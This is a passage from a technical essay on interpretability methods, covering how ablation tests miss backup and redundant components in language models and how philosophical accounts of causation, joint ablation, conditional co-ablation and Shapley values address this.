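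The self-repairing network that McGrath and colleagues described shows why. Its later part adds $u$ whenever $x$ differs from $u$. If $u$ is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the others, setting $x$ to zero leaves the output correct on every input, because the later part supplies whatever is missing. Optimal ablation would therefore set $x$ to zero and give it an importance of zero. Mean ablation would make $x$ look important, but only because the replacement value is itself added to the output. Optimal ablation removes this spoofing but does not prevent the repair.

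### Gross and net contributions

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is when its direct effect is large and later components completely repair its removal. If repair were a reaction to damage, the total effect would be misleading, because the ablation would trigger behaviour that the intact network never shows. The dose experiments make it less plausible that counterweights react to damage. In the small counterweight network, $b$ always cancels 0.7 of the 1 that $a$ adds, so the output never gets more than 0.3 from $a$, and a total effect of 0.3 is correct.

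On this view, the missing 0.7 was never repaired. It looks like repair only because the experimenter took the direct effect as the expected loss. The direct effect is like pay before tax, and the total effect is like pay after tax. Someone who earns $1,000 a week and pays $300 in tax loses only $700 a week when the job ends, because the other $300 was already going to tax.

With a backup, the total effect measures the output's loss as accurately as it does with a counterweight, but it means something different. Suppose a person loses a job and their partner takes on extra work that earns $700 a week. The household's income hardly changes, but it would be wrong to conclude that the job had paid almost nothing. The small loss depends on a second source of income, which a counterweight does not provide, and losing both sources would be far worse.

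The total effect can also vary between inputs, because different neurons oppose the component on different text. Later neurons might cancel almost all of a component's signal on factual prompts but leave most of it in place on others, so a total effect of 0.3 describes the component only on the inputs tested and with the rest of the network intact.

Even a signal with no net effect, as with complete erasure, may be useful if other parts of the network read it before the cancellation. Total effect is the right measure of how much an output depends on a component. The ablation criterion also uses total effect to decide whether the network represents the property at all, but a signal that later neurons mostly cancel can fall below any threshold while the variable still carries the property in every run.

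## Causation when there are backups: holding other parts fixed

The ablation criterion works like the legal but-for test, under which something counts as a cause of an event only if the event would not have happened without it. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when a cause has a backup, and some of their proposed fixes apply to neural networks almost unchanged.

### Overdetermination and preemption

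An event is overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each enough by itself to produce it, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house burned down by a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. It suggests that a network's behaviour may also be overdetermined if the behaviour survives the removal of a part.

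In preemption, one cause produces the effect before another sufficient cause can. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle a split second before Billy does. Her rock shatters the bottle, and Billy's arrives too late. Billy's rock would have shattered it without her throw, so the shattering did not depend on her throw. Suzy still clearly broke the bottle, whereas in the house fire example it is hard to favour one cause over the other.

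Among the small networks, the one with two live copies is a case of overdetermination, and the one with a full backup is a case of preemption. Mueller classifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that in such cases ablation finds the main part and misses only the backup. That is true when repair is partial, but ablation misses both parts if the backup is complete.

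*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses Mueller's argument to interpret the finding that circuits with different parts can perform the same function. Some of its results could mean that the model contains redundant circuits, or only that the extraction method has several equally good answers. According to the paper, telling these possibilities apart would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

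### Chains of dependence

In Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, with each event depending on the one before, even if the effect does not depend directly on the cause. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), uses a diagram of neurons to explain how this handles some cases of preemption. Neuron $c$ fires and makes $d$ fire, which makes $e$ fire. Another neuron, $a$, would have made $e$ fire through $b$, but $c$ also blocks $b$. Without $c$, then, $e$ would have fired anyway. But $d$ depends on $c$, and $e$ depends on $d* because $b$ is already blocked by the time $d$ fires, so the theory counts $c$ as a cause of $e$.

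The direct effect of a component in a transformer fits the same pattern. In the full backup network, $a$ adds 1 to the sum, which keeps the backup inactive. Deleting that 1 after the backup has run lowers the output by 1, because the backup can no longer respond. The output depends on $a$'s contribution to the final sum, and that contribution depends on $a$, so $a$ is a cause by Lewis's definition even though its total effect is zero.

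In what philosophers call late preemption, nothing blocks the backup until the effect occurs, and the chain of dependence breaks. Billy's rock misses only because Suzy's has already shattered the bottle. If Suzy's rock had been removed at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle instead, so the shattering doesn't depend on any event in that flight. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, so its output cannot switch off a backup within the same run. But a similar problem arises if an experimenter tracks only the running total in the residual stream. After the backup's layer, the total is 1 with or without $a$, so the chain is lost unless the experimenter treats $a$'s own contribution as a separate variable.

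One could reply that Suzy's throw does make a difference, because without it the bottle would have shattered slightly later or differently. Hall answers with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" that carries a computer and a propulsion system. If Suzy's throw were off by the slightest amount, the Smart Rock would shatter the bottle at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way. Suzy's throw still shatters the bottle, though it makes no difference even to the details. Similarly, if a network has a complete backup for a component, ablating the component doesn't change the output at all, so lowering the threshold in the ablation criterion would not help.

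Defining causation by chains of dependence can also count things as causes that most people would reject. In an example Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to live. Complete erasure has the same structure. The output of 0 depends on the eraser $b$, and $b$ depends on $a$, but the output does not depend on $a$. Mueller expects that dependence in networks will usually be lost along a chain unless all the information passes through one bottleneck, and advises researchers to read each connection in a circuit diagram only as a local relationship.

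According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory.

### Dependence and production

Hall concludes that people have two concepts of causation. The but-for test measures one, which he calls dependence. In the other, production, a cause helps to bring about its effect. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it.

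Dependence can also occur without production. In Hall's example, Suzy is now a bomber pilot, and Billy escorts her in a fighter plane. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy who would have shot her down, and she bombs the target without noticing. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from the shot to the bombing. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small play a similar role to Billy's shot. The model's preference for "Mary" depends on them, but they do not write "Mary" to the output. They make the name movers attend less to "John". The parallel is loose, because their signal does reach the name movers.

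In the argument against the ablation criterion, "the network uses the variable" meant that the variable's value contributes to the output on the inputs in question. This is closer to production than to dependence. In the full backup network, $a$ wrote the 1 in the output, whatever would have happened without it. The criterion tests dependence, so it can reject a variable that produces the output. A defender of the criterion could define use as dependence instead. That is reasonable for someone who wants to disable a behaviour and needs to know what removing a part will do, but someone who wants to know how the network arrived at its answer needs to know what produced it.

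Production is harder to test because it lacks an agreed definition. Hall offers a definition only as speculation, and says he is much more confident in the distinction than in his analysis. In *Causal Reality*, Michael Strevens rejects the idea of two separate concepts and proposes a single kind of causal relation that people talk about at two levels. Mueller considers a theory in which a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect, but doubts that transformers have an obvious one. Mueller prefers to keep counterfactual tests and interpret them more carefully, because researchers can intervene on any part of a network.

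One of Hall's claims about production does suggest a test. He holds that whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. If Suzy's rock would have counted as the cause with Billy absent, it still counts when Billy throws too, as long as its path is essentially the same. In a network, the test is to remove $b$ and then check whether the output depends on $a$. By this test, each of the two live copies produces the output. The result can't be applied to the intact network if removing $b$ also changes the computation from $a$ to the output, because the process is then no longer the same.

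### Halpern's definition

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined when one particular event causes another, which they call actual causation. They updated the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The definition starts from a list of variables, an equation for each, and a context that fixes the starting values. In a neural network, the context is the input and the equations are the network's computation.

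A set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is then an actual cause of an event $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

1. $X$ really had the values $x$, and $\varphi$ really happened.
2. There are other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and alternative values $x'$ for $X$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents $\varphi$. In symbols,

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi.$$

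3. No smaller subset of $X$ satisfies the first two conditions.

The set $W$ can be empty, so any single variable that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause. When a cause consists of several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. The witness consists of the variables held fixed, their values and the alternative value $x'$.

In the rock-throwing example, the variables are whether each child throws, whether each rock hits the bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw is a cause. If we instead remove Billy's throw, the bottle still shatters whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

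The definition needs a yes-or-no event, but the small networks have numerical outputs. Let $\varphi$ be the event that the output is at least as high as in the intact run, and let zero be the only alternative value, as in an ablation.

| Network | Intact output | $a$ removed, $b$ free | $a$ removed, $b$ held at its intact value | Status of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle variable | 1 | 1 | 1 | not a cause |
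| Two live copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | part of a cause, together with $b$ |
| Full backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | cause |
| Partial backup | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | cause |
| Counterweight | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | cause |
| Complete erasure | 0 | 0 | −1 | cause |

The definition now correctly distinguishes the full backup from the idle variable, because holding the dormant backup at 0 makes $a$ a cause. The backup is not part of a cause, since $a$ alone satisfies condition 2 and condition 3 excludes anything unnecessary. For the counterweight and the partial backup, $a$ is a cause even if nothing is held fixed, although the table shows that the size of its effect depends on whether $b$ is free to change.

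With the two live copies, holding $b$ fixed does not show that $a$ alone is a cause, because $b$ stays at its actual value of 1 and so does the output. Only removing both copies prevents the event, so the pair is the cause and each copy is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition counted each copy as a cause, because they allowed an experimenter to set $b$ to 0 even though its actual value was 1. Halpern sees merit in both verdicts. An advantage of his version is that it distinguishes redundant parts from steps that are all required. When $y = a \times b$, removing either part prevents the output, so each is a cause. Other definitions still count each redundant copy as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a line of work that defines a cause as a necessary element of some set that is sufficient for the outcome. Each copy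 meets this definition because it is sufficient by itself.

Which parts count as causes also depends on which variables are included. In the network $y=\max(a,c)$ with $a=c=1$, the cause of the output is the pair. If the network instead computes the same function as $a + \text{ReLU}(c-a)$, with a neuron for the second term, holding that neuron at its intact value of 0 makes $a$ a cause by itself and leaves $c$ with no part in the cause. Computing it as $c + \text{ReLU}(a-c)$ makes $c$ the cause instead. In Gong and colleagues' construction, the backup is active in the intact run, so holding its activation fixed does not stop it from replacing the main path. An experimenter would have to hold fixed its contribution to the output, which is zero until the main path fails.

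Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage. In one of his examples, lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire, and only the two together are a cause. If the model also includes variables for whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, then the lightning and the match are each a cause. He argues that including these variables implies that one cares how the fire came about. In a trained network, the weights determine which neurons exist. But a researcher looking for features among directions in the residual stream has much more freedom in choosing variables, and therefore in deciding whether there is one feature or a redundant pair.

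### Whether an erased variable causes the output

In complete erasure, the output is 0 with or without $a$, but $a$ still counts as a cause of it. This is because removing $a$ while holding $b$ at −1 lowers the output to −1. In that sense $a$ keeps the output from falling, even though $b$ subtracts 1 only because $a$ is there.

Halpern discusses a story with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, which the assassin would not have done without the antidote. The victim survives. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the victim would have died if the assassin had added the poison and the bodyguard had not added the antidote. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable, since the antidote only neutralized a threat it had brought about.

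His remedy is to exclude witnesses that require an abnormal situation, such as a world in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story. In the erasure network, a run with $a=0$ and $b=-1$ is abnormal in the same way because it contradicts the equation $b=-a$. But the full backup needs such a run too, since holding $b$ at 0 with $a$ removed contradicts the equation that turns the backup on. A rule against every run that the network could not produce on the same input would therefore reject the most useful verdict in the table along with the erased variable.

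An experimenter could use a weaker rule and accept a frozen run only if its combination of values also occurs on some ordinary input. This would distinguish the self-repair network of McGrath and colleagues from the erasure network. In the self-repair network, both $x$ and the later part are zero when the input is zero, so the frozen values occur together on an input that lacks the information. No input to the erasure network makes $a$ zero and $b$ equal to −1. The rule would be difficult to apply to real activations, which have thousands of entries and almost never repeat exactly, so the experimenter would need a standard for how close a match must be.

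The event $\varphi$ can be the value of a middle-layer variable computed from $a$ before the erasure, rather than something about the final output. In that case $a$ qualifies as a cause even if we hold nothing fixed. In Mueller's example from Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading up to it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the output to explain. The new circuit contained features for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original search had left such features out because it kept only components that measurably changed the final prediction.

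### What to freeze

Interpretability researchers already hold other parts of a network fixed when they measure a component's direct effect. This applies Halpern's second condition with $W$ containing every variable except the component and the output. A component therefore satisfies the condition if removing its direct effect is enough to prevent the event, even if later layers would fully repair the removal.

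A component can also cause an output without affecting it directly. Suppose $a=1$, a relay $c$ copies $a$, and the output is $y=c+b$, where the backup $b$ is 0 and rises to 1 if $c$ becomes 0. The table gives the output when $a$ is removed.

| Parts held at their intact values | $c$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (total effect) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both $b$ and $c$ (direct effect) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
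| Only $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither standard measure detects $a$, although the whole output comes from it. To detect it, the experimenter must freeze the backup and leave the relay free. Freezing too much can hide a cause even when there is no backup. Halpern makes this point against an earlier definition by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which examines one causal path at a time and freezes everything off it. Suppose $a$ feeds two relays and either is enough for the output. The output depends on $a$, but testing the path through one relay while the other is frozen doesn't reveal this.

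McGrath and colleagues asked whether an output is due to the attention layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after that layer is ablated, and suggested that actual causality might help answer this. Under Halpern's definition, attention layer 18 of the Chinchilla model is a cause of a high enough logit, because removing it lowers the logit when layer 20, which otherwise compensates, is held at its intact output. The increase in layer 20's contribution cannot be a cause of the intact output, because the definition's first condition requires a cause to have actually happened, and the increase happens only after the ablation. Whatever layer 20 contributed in the intact run may be another cause.

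### Too many causes

The main objection to this approach is that it allows too much freedom in choosing what to hold fixed. If an experimenter may hold any parts at any values, some choice will make almost anything look like a cause. The original definition had this problem despite its restrictions. In a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, $A$ loads $B$'s gun, $B$ does not shoot, and $C$ shoots a prisoner with another gun. The original definition counted $A$'s loading as a cause of the death, because the loading would have made a difference if $B$ had shot and $C$ had not. Halpern called the constraints too liberal in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) and argued that the equations alone are not enough to determine what causes what.

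The 2015 version lets an experimenter hold variables only at their actual values, so $B$'s gun stays unfired and the loading is not a cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts this version for neural networks, partly because it avoids such spurious causes. But the 2015 version doesn't specify which variables to hold, and something can count as a cause if changing it alters the outcome under just one choice of held variables.

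A large network can leave a great deal of freedom in choosing which parts to hold fixed. Suppose a component has no direct effect on the output, but removing it makes ten later neurons raise the output by 0.05 each and ten others lower it by 0.05 each. If these changes add up, the total effect is zero. Removing the component lowers the output by 0.5 if the ten neurons that raise it are frozen, and raises it by 0.5 if the other ten are frozen. If the threshold for a change in output is below 0.5, the component counts as a cause, although removing it would normally leave the output unchanged. Rushing and Nanda found a similar pattern of small, mostly cancelling changes in real models.

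Trying every set of components to freeze is also infeasible. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 has 24 later heads, which makes about 16.8 million possible sets before counting any neurons. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete in general, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Another problem concerns variables that only choose between routes. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts fail for a principled reason, because the strategy these accounts use for overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results for switches and for one kind of double prevention. In Halpern's version of the switch example, an engineer flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. But if we hold fixed that the train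 did not take the left-hand track, flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern again rejects this witness as abnormal.

A network could have a variable $g$ that sets which of two heads copies "Mary", the first when $g=1$ and the second when $g=0$. The output is $g+(1-g)$, which has the same form as the full backup, so no rule based only on the equations can accept the main part of a backup network and reject the switch $g$. However, a name mover's output shows which name the model is about to predict, while $g$ is the same whether the name is "Mary" or "John". This favours a definition like that of Barez and colleagues, which requires a feature to be predictive of the property as well as causally relevant.

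In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take up Mueller's argument but average over many random draws to avoid choosing a favourable set. In each draw, they replace the outputs of a random set of heads with those from a different prompt, hold some later heads at their intact values, and measure the loss. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74 when each group was replaced with nothing held fixed. After averaging, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The averaged scores also include draws in which name movers and backups change together, so freezing alone may not explain the reversal.

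Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a less clear benefit from freezing when they used the method to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They judged each circuit by how much performance it could support by itself, how much performance the model lost without it, and how far that loss exceeded the damage to other tasks. Holding all eligible later heads fixed during the search worsened all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it made the circuits more specific to their task but worsened the other two scores. They have no principled account of when freezing will help.

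These results are not strong evidence against freezing as a test of use, because every final evaluation let the remaining heads respond. The researchers searched for parts that produce the output when backups cannot respond, then judged those parts by how much the output depends on them when backups can respond.

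## Removing parts together and sharing out the credit

An experimenter who suspects that a component has a backup can freeze the backup or remove it along with the component. Joint ablation, the second option, avoids having to decide which combinations of frozen and free values are normal, but the experimenter still has to choose what to remove.

Let $v(M)$ be the fall in the output when an experimenter removes the set of parts $M$ and lets everything else respond. The conditional importance of $a$ given $b$ is then

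$$v(a\mid b) = v(ab) - v(b).$$

For the network with two live copies, $v(a)=0$, $v(b)=0$ and $v(ab)=1$, so each copy has a conditional importance of 1 given the other. The interaction between two parts is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(a,b) = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b).$$

Here the interaction is $1-0-0=1$, so the whole effect is interaction, and single ablations reveal none of it. Combining the two formulas gives $v(a\mid b) = v(a) + I(a,b)$, so the interaction is the amount by which $a$ becomes more important once $b$ is gone, and vice versa.

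| Network | $v(a)$ | $v(b)$ | $v(ab)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle variable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two live copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Counterweight | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Complete erasure | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two required steps, $y = a \times b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction does not prove redundancy, because the partial backup and the counterweight both have an interaction of 0.7. With the partial backup, removing $b$ lowers the output by 0.7, but only after $a$ is gone. With the counterweight, removing $b$ raises the output by 0.7, but only while $a$ is still there.

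Positive interactions can be large in trained transformers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports removing four of the 16 heads in a transformer's first layer. The intact model's accuracy on the task was 0.843. Removing the heads one at a time gave 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596, so the separate losses add up to 0.366. Removing all four together reduced accuracy to 0.151, a loss of 0.692. Removing a control set of four other heads from the same layer left it at 0.847. Because the measure is accuracy, some of the extra loss may come from small drops in confidence that change answers only when they add up, as in Ye's sorting networks.

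The opposite pattern also occurs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined groups of heads that help a model predict the second occurrence of a block of random tokens. In four models, removing the five strongest induction heads and, separately, removing the rest of their group had effects that added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of heads in the Mary and John circuit. Each pair consisted of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads that supply it with information about the repeated name. All 36 pairs had a negative interaction, as one would expect of steps in a chain.

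### Ranking parts by how much their importance grows

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, uses conditional importance to search for backups. The experimenter supplies a set $S$ of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers. For each other component $u$, the method compares the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model with the effect of removing $u$ when $S$ is already gone. If $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the set $M$, and $z_\emptyset$ the vector in the intact run, the score is

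$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over the text. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of one half, and an ablation lowers one token's logit by 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The average change is −0.5, both tokens differ from it by 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. If the ablation lowers both logits by 1, the variance is zero and the probabilities do not change.

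Because $\mathcal{E}$ ignores direction, the score distinguishes the two networks that have the same interaction. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared change in $y$, removing $a$ raises the partial backup's effect from 0 to 0.49, for a score of +0.49, and lowers the counterweight's effect from 0.49 to 0, for a score of −0.49. A live copy and a full backup both score +1.

The theoretical case for the method is Gong and colleagues' proof, in which a backup and an idle part look identical in the intact run. In that construction the backup's score is positive and the idle part's is zero. But the proof leaves out second derivatives, which can also be computed from the intact model. The bracket in the construction is $q + (1-q)a_b$. Its mixed second derivative with respect to $q$ and $a_b$ is −1, and the same derivative for the idle part is zero. A score based on pairs of components could therefore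 distinguish the backup from the idle part without removing anything, at least where the network's response is smooth.

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers cut the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their importance grows after the removal, found these backups with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect after the removal gave 0.758, so subtracting the intact effect improves the ranking considerably.

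Two controls make it less likely that the ranking reflects general damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them harmed the task, and in how far it shifted the output. Removing those sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalization divisors at their values from the intact model, as Rushing and Nanda recommend, raised the AUROC for the real name movers to 0.983.

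The list of eight is a weak reference, however, because Wang and colleagues did not require a head's effect to grow after the name movers are removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that three of the eight (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers are present. A better test is to check whether the selected heads do the repairing. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze eight selected heads at their intact outputs. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered it by 0.03, and freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

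The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran the same comparison on 12 cases from four groups of heads, including S-inhibition and induction heads, and correlated the score's ranking with how much repair each head did on separate prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. With a correlation this weak, the ranking would be of little use for deciding whether a particular head is a backup. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

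The method also depends on the set $S$ that the experimenter supplies. If there are two equal copies and $S$ is empty, both score zero, so the method, like a greedy search, has no starting point. With three live copies, the experimenter has to put two in $S$ before the third gets a nonzero score. Conditional co-ablation is therefore a way to complete a circuit that someone has already partly found.

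A head can also begin to help without its score rising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that removing head 11.2 from the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers have been removed lowers the difference by 0.24. The head has switched from hurting to helping, but the size of its effect has shrunk. If a score measured only the change in the size of a head's effect on the logit difference, it would rank this head below an idle one. Gong and colleagues' score uses the whole output distribution, so it may treat the head differently.

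### Interactions inside a single ablation

Ablating one head also involves an interaction, because the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show this for ablations that replace a head's output with its output on a matched prompt, a technique known as activation patching. Let $x$ be the Mary and John sentence and $x'$ the version with three different names. Let $Y(x, h')$ be the output on $x$ when the head's value comes from $x'$, and $Y(x', h)$ the output on $x'$ when the head's value comes from $x$. Then

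$$\underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x,h')}_{\text{effect of the ablation}} = \underbrace{Y(x',h) - Y(x')}_{\text{pure effect}} + \text{INT}.$$

The pure effect is the effect of the head's original output when no other part of the network has information from $x$. INT, the remainder, measures how much the head's contribution depends on the information in the other parts. Researchers have used the gap between the two effects to distinguish AND from OR arrangements of parts.

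When two live copies each equal 1 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$, replacing one leaves the output at 1, so the ablation effect is 0. Supplying one copy's value on $x$ to the run on $x'$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so the pure effect is 1 and INT is −1. This sign is the opposite of the one in the table of small networks because INT is the head's effect when the other copy is present minus its effect when the other copy is absent.

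Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small comes close to this. Its pure effect on the logit difference is 2.575, the largest of any head, but its INT is −2.281, so the measured effect of ablating it is only 0.294, which ranks 12th. The four backup heads that copy "Mary" in the intact model rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect and between 15th and 128th by ablation.

A negative INT shows that something else in the model makes a head more dispensable, but doesn't identify what, so it need not mean redundancy with the name movers. Three of those four heads are 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, whose effect hardly depends on the name movers. Heads with little INT can also be backups for the name movers. The INT of 10.2 is only −0.07, yet its ablation effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are removed.

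The size of INT depends on the experiment as well as the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor measures how curved the later computation $\Psi$ is. If the two prompts are nearly alike, or if the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is small and removal and restoration agree. When the second prompt merely swapped the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by the two effects had a correlation of 0.919. With three different names it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. An experimenter can therefore make hidden redundancy appear or disappear by the choice of replacement prompt.

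This also affects the benchmarks for circuit-finding methods. Many of these benchmarks use small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from a known program. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component and prompt pair in 99 of 129 such transformers, so a method can do well on most of these networks and still fail where parts back each other up.

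Interactions between groups of heads can reverse a group's role, so no single number describes the group's effect both with and without the others. Ablating the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but removing them once the circuit had been ablated raised the difference by 1.08.

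### Shapley values and degrees of responsibility

One response to interactions is to divide the joint effect among the parts. The best-known rule comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a coalition. Remove the parts one at a time in a random order and record how much the output falls at each step. A part's Shapley value is its average fall over all possible orders:

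$$\phi_i = \sum_{M\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|M|!\,(n-|M|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(M\cup\{i\})-v(M)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the rule to neurons in 2020. For two parts it reduces to $\phi_a = v(a) + \tfrac12 I(a,b)$, so each part keeps its separate effect and half of the interaction. Each of two live copies receives ½, and the shares of all parts always add up to the effect of removing everything.

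Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, the degree of responsibility, based on Halpern's work on actual causation. A variable's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on it. A variable that cannot be a cause gets 0. Each of two live copies gets ½ here too, because the outcome depends on one copy only after the other is removed.

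The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility can differ, for example in a vote. Suppose 11 people vote unanimously and six votes are enough to win. If voters switch sides one at a time in random order, the result flips when the sixth voter switches. Each person is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. Each person's degree of responsibility is $1/(5+1)$, or 1/6, because five others have to switch before that person's vote decides the result. The responsibilities add up to 11/6 rather than 1, so they are not shares of the credit.

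| Case | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote of 11 | 1/11 each | 1/6 each |
| Two live copies | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Two required steps | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Full backup | ½ for the main part, ½ for the backup | 1 for the main part, 0 for the backup |

The Shapley value gives two redundant copies the same credit as two indispensable steps, although ablating one copy does nothing and ablating one step destroys the output. It also gives a dormant backup as much credit as the part that produced the output. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the cases in both comparisons. The main part gets 1 because holding the backup at its actual value of 0 requires no change, and the backup gets 0 because a value of 0 contributed nothing. But responsibility applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so an experimenter must again choose a threshold for logits.

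Testing one variable at a time against a fixed cutoff still misses redundant parts when there are enough of them, even if the score is a Shapley value or a degree of responsibility. With ten live copies, each scores 1/10 on both measures, so a cutoff of 0.5 rejects all ten. Each copy's conditional importance, measured with the other nine removed, is still 1. Shapley values measure how much of the output each part accounts for, so conditional importance is better suited to testing whether a part can supply the output at all.

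Averaging can also hide interactions. If we treat the Mary and John circuit and the 118 heads outside it as two players, the outside heads get $(1.44 - 1.08)/2 = 0.18$. This makes them look almost irrelevant, even though they help by 1.44 in one case and harm by 1.08 in the other, depending on whether the circuit is present.

### Dividing the weights instead

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and trains a second network to mark the pieces that matter for each token, instead of dividing credit by degrees among heads and neurons. Every set of pieces that includes all the marked ones must be enough to reproduce the model's output, while a penalty keeps the number of marked pieces low. If two pieces cancel, so that one can remove both together but not either alone, the rule marks both.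 How it would treat two interchangeable pieces has to be inferred. Marking neither would fail, because a set that lacks both does not reproduce the output. Marking one would pass, and marking both would pass at a higher penalty. The method should therefore mark one copy and treat the other as dispensable, with nothing in the rule to decide which. That fits poorly with the paper's description of a fully marked piece as one that cannot be removed without affecting the output, because either copy can be removed alone.

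### Redundancy during training

Two parts of a network can overlap at one point in training and not at another. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, through versions saved during training. The heads, 3.1 and 3.2 (the paper counts layers from one), attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated". Rivière and Trott measured how well the model's internal representations of such words predicted human judgments of whether two uses have related meanings, then disabled the heads separately and together.

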